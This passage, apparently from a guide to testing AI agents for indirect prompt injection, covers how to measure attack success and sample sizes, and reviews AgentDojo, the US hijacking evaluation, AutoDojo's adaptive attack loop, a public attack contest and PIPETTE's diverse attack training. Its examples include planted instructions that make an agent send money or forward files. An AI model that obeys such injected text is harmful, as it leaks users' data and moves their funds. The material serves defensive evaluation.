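Suppose a team runs the hostile-mail case 200 times. The assistant forwards the file in 8 runs and completes the briefing in 180. It does both in 6 of those runs. The attack success rate is 4% and task completion is 90%, but only 174 runs, or 87%, end with a finished briefing and no leak. The team should report this third figure too, because an assistant can complete the user's task and carry out the attack in the same run.

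Researchers differ on whether an attack counts as successful if the agent doesn't finish the user's task. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 28.8% if the agent must also finish the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* set this stricter requirement for its human contest but not for its automated attacks.

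Many research papers report the share of harmless tasks completed instead of the false refusal rate. These measures differ because a weak model fails many tasks without refusing anything. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed only 61.86% of harmless tasks with no defence. To measure how much a defence reduces task completion, a team therefore has to run the same harmless tasks with and without it.

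Whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario can change the result even more than how success is defined. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. The per-attempt rate averages attempts by participants of very mixed ability.

### How many runs are enough

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A team that tried it only ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success and missing the problem.

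A clean result sets a limit on how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Independent runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
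| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

If an attack fails in all 300 runs, a team can say that its success rate is probably below about 1%. With one success in 300, the bound is about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the attacks tested, under the conditions of the test. It also assumes independent runs, and repeating one e-mail 300 times gives information only about that e-mail. If the test set-up always chooses the model's most likely next token, as the PIPETTE tests did, repeating the same text adds almost nothing. Running 30 versions ten times each provides less evidence about new wordings than running 300 separately written versions once each, because the ten runs of each version share the same text.

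Because the number of test runs is limited, testers must choose between covering many cases and making many attempts at each. He and colleagues had 420 pairs of user tasks and attack goals. Their two automated attacks each made about 250 attempts per pair, so testing all 420 could have taken 209,160 runs for every defence. They therefore tested only 40 pairs already known to be vulnerable, as they did when comparing seven defences. This is a sensible way to stress a defence, but it does not estimate the defence's general failure rate.

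The 40 pairs also cover only 17 different attack goals, and all ten pairs in the simulated Slack workspace have the same goal. A team that writes its own cases should count goals and routes separately. Otherwise, it may overestimate how many different risks it has tested.

### AgentDojo and the US government's test

Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich created. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, it measures how well agents do realistic tasks and how well they resist hostile data returned by their tools. Its main version simulates office work, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking.

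Each security test combines a user task with an attack goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a text file where an attacker has planted an instruction to send money to another account. The agent runs its usual loop, and its tool calls change the simulated account. Code then checks whether the agent paid the bill and whether it made the attacker's transfer.

AgentDojo's design follows much of the procedure above, since it evaluates effects and measures the user's task separately from the attacker's. But it comes with fixed attack texts. It also has no browser to display the agent's answer, so a team testing for leaks through images has to add one.

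NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes a version of the AgentDojo benchmark built by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection, reports the results of a test published in January 2025. Existing attacks succeeded in 11% of cases and newly devised ones in 81%, so a team that had tried only the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate about sevenfold. The test predates today's leading models, so neither figure describes a current assistant.

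Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating the institute's attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. As with Claude Opus 4.5, the rise was smaller than independent attempts would produce, which suggests that some attacks work far more reliably than others. A team should examine each case separately before averaging the results.

### AutoDojo's adaptive attacks

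The US test relied on people to devise new attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this step so that other researchers can repeat it. Its program starts with known attacks and keeps a ranking of those that work best. A language model uses the ranking to infer the likely type of defence and write a new attack. The program tests this attack with several user requests that would lead the agent to read the same text, counts the successes and updates the ranking. It repeats this process six times for each attack goal.

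The attacker in this set-up sees only whether the attack succeeded, and doesn't know the model's internals or which defence is running. The program scores each text on several requests because a real attacker who plants a hotel review can't know what the next user will ask.

The biggest change was for PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from zero to only 4.6%. Testing with fixed attacks alone would have given PIGuard a perfect score with both models. Two of the researchers had helped develop PIGuard, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

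Defences that limit an agent's actions or track where data came from generally held up better. Adapting the attacks did not raise their success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. ROPE, which checks where sensitive values in a tool call came from, also did well, but Ma and colleagues developed it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

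AutoDojo's results are also a reason to include vague requests in abuse cases. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some specify the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others specify the action but leave details to a file, as with the bill. The vaguest let the content determine the action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. AutoDojo's attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the vaguest ones. A team testing the mail-briefing assistant should therefore try "deal with today's mail" as well as "summarise today's mail", if users can ask for both.

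Chen and colleagues found that adapting the attacks increased their success less on AgentDojo with four newer models. The success rate rose from 11.6% to 17.5% on the most resistant model and from 32.9% to 47.8% on the least resistant. On another benchmark, the fixed attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.1, but the adapted ones succeeded in 33% of cases. A model that resists every fixed attack can therefore still be vulnerable to adapted ones, even if it is recent and has no separate classifier.

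### Attacks collected from people

Dziemian and colleagues collected their attacks from the public. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, so they probably succeeded more often than an outsider would. But each participant had only one turn to influence the agent, whereas a real attacker might continue over several messages.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of working attacks, the success rate would have fallen. A shorter contest would have found fewer of the models' weaknesses.

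The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. After a company upgrades to a more resistant model, its old regression tests may therefore all pass even though an attack designed for the new model would succeed. The company should keep the old tests to catch repairs that stop working, and add attacks found by testing the new model.

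The contest also shows how misleading a count of successful attacks can be. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models but used only one technique. A model trained to recognise that technique's wording might block all 63 and still fail against a technique that appears only once in the collection.

### When the larger collection trained the weaker defence

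He et al. tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a better defence. They used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both with three attack methods that neither had faced. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and used two training methods. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce recorded actions that ignore the injection. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task and receives a reward if it finishes without obeying the attacker.

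The table shows the highest number of successful attacks out of 40 for any of the three methods. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |
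| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, yet it gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Help Net Security led its November 2026 report with this result, but it is less solid than it looks because, apart from the first row, the two collections' results differ by only one or two tasks, and a second training run could easily reverse such a small difference.

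PIPETTE's results fit the explanation that variety matters more than size. Its attack generator also earns a reward for success, plus an additional reward for using a new technique. Every 25 training steps, the system sorts the successful attacks into a dictionary of up to 32 techniques. A language model then gives each new attack a score E, from 0 to 1, for how completely the dictionary explains it. The additional reward is s × (1 − E), where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, so rewording a familiar technique earns almost nothing extra.

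PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three for both models, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and it also produced the strongest defence in every row, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The researchers say that they haven't checked the language model's judgements of technique against people's, and that lack of variety may not be the only cause of the difference. The generators also sampled different numbers of attacks.

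PIPETTE is probably a later version of RETA, which the same four researchers published earlier in 2026. For RETA, He and colleagues had already rewarded variety in the training attacks, taught the model to check its actions against the user's task, and tested defences on 40 vulnerable cases. PIPETTE adds a training signal for individual words of the model's output. PIPETTE doesn't cite RETA or mention a connection, so the evidence for a link is the overlap in researchers and methods. Either way, the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

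A testing team should report how many techniques, routes and goals its attacks cover. A claim that an assistant withstood 10,000 attacks means little if the attacks differ only in wording.

### What testing tools automate

Several free tools automate the repetitive parts of testing. Nvidia's scanner, garak, has a library of probes, which send known kinds of attack to a model, and detectors, which check the answers for signs of failure. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building attacks. It can rewrite a prompt in many ways, hold a multi-turn conversation, place hostile text in a document for the target to process, and score and store the results. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs whole agent tasks, and the US version of AgentDojo includes a connection to it. AutoDojo's code is also public.

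These tools save a lot of time on steps 4 and 6 of the procedure, because a team can run the same cases overnight after every update. They can also try far more variations in wording than a person would have the patience to write.

A person, not a tool, has to decide which cases matter to the company, because the decision depends on knowing, for example, that outsiders can read the shared calendar or that the finance team pays invoices from the morning briefing. Someone also has to decide what the assistant should do with an ambiguous message, such as a supplier's genuine request for a file that may be confidential.

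A scanner connected only to the model will miss most of the five cases in the table, because their evidence is in files, tool logs and network requests. To catch them, the team has to connect the scanner to the real product and write checks for those effects. For the outward image, setting up a test server that recognises the marker might take an afternoon, and the server would then record whether a request arrived.

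Automated scores also need checking by hand. In the public contest, a reply passed if it scored above 7 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues took this threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. Teams that use a language model as a judge should read a sample of both passes and failures, because a judge that misses one kind of success will miss it in every run. They can then replace the judge with code wherever the required behaviour has an observable effect, and keep the language model for questions such as whether a summary misleads its reader.
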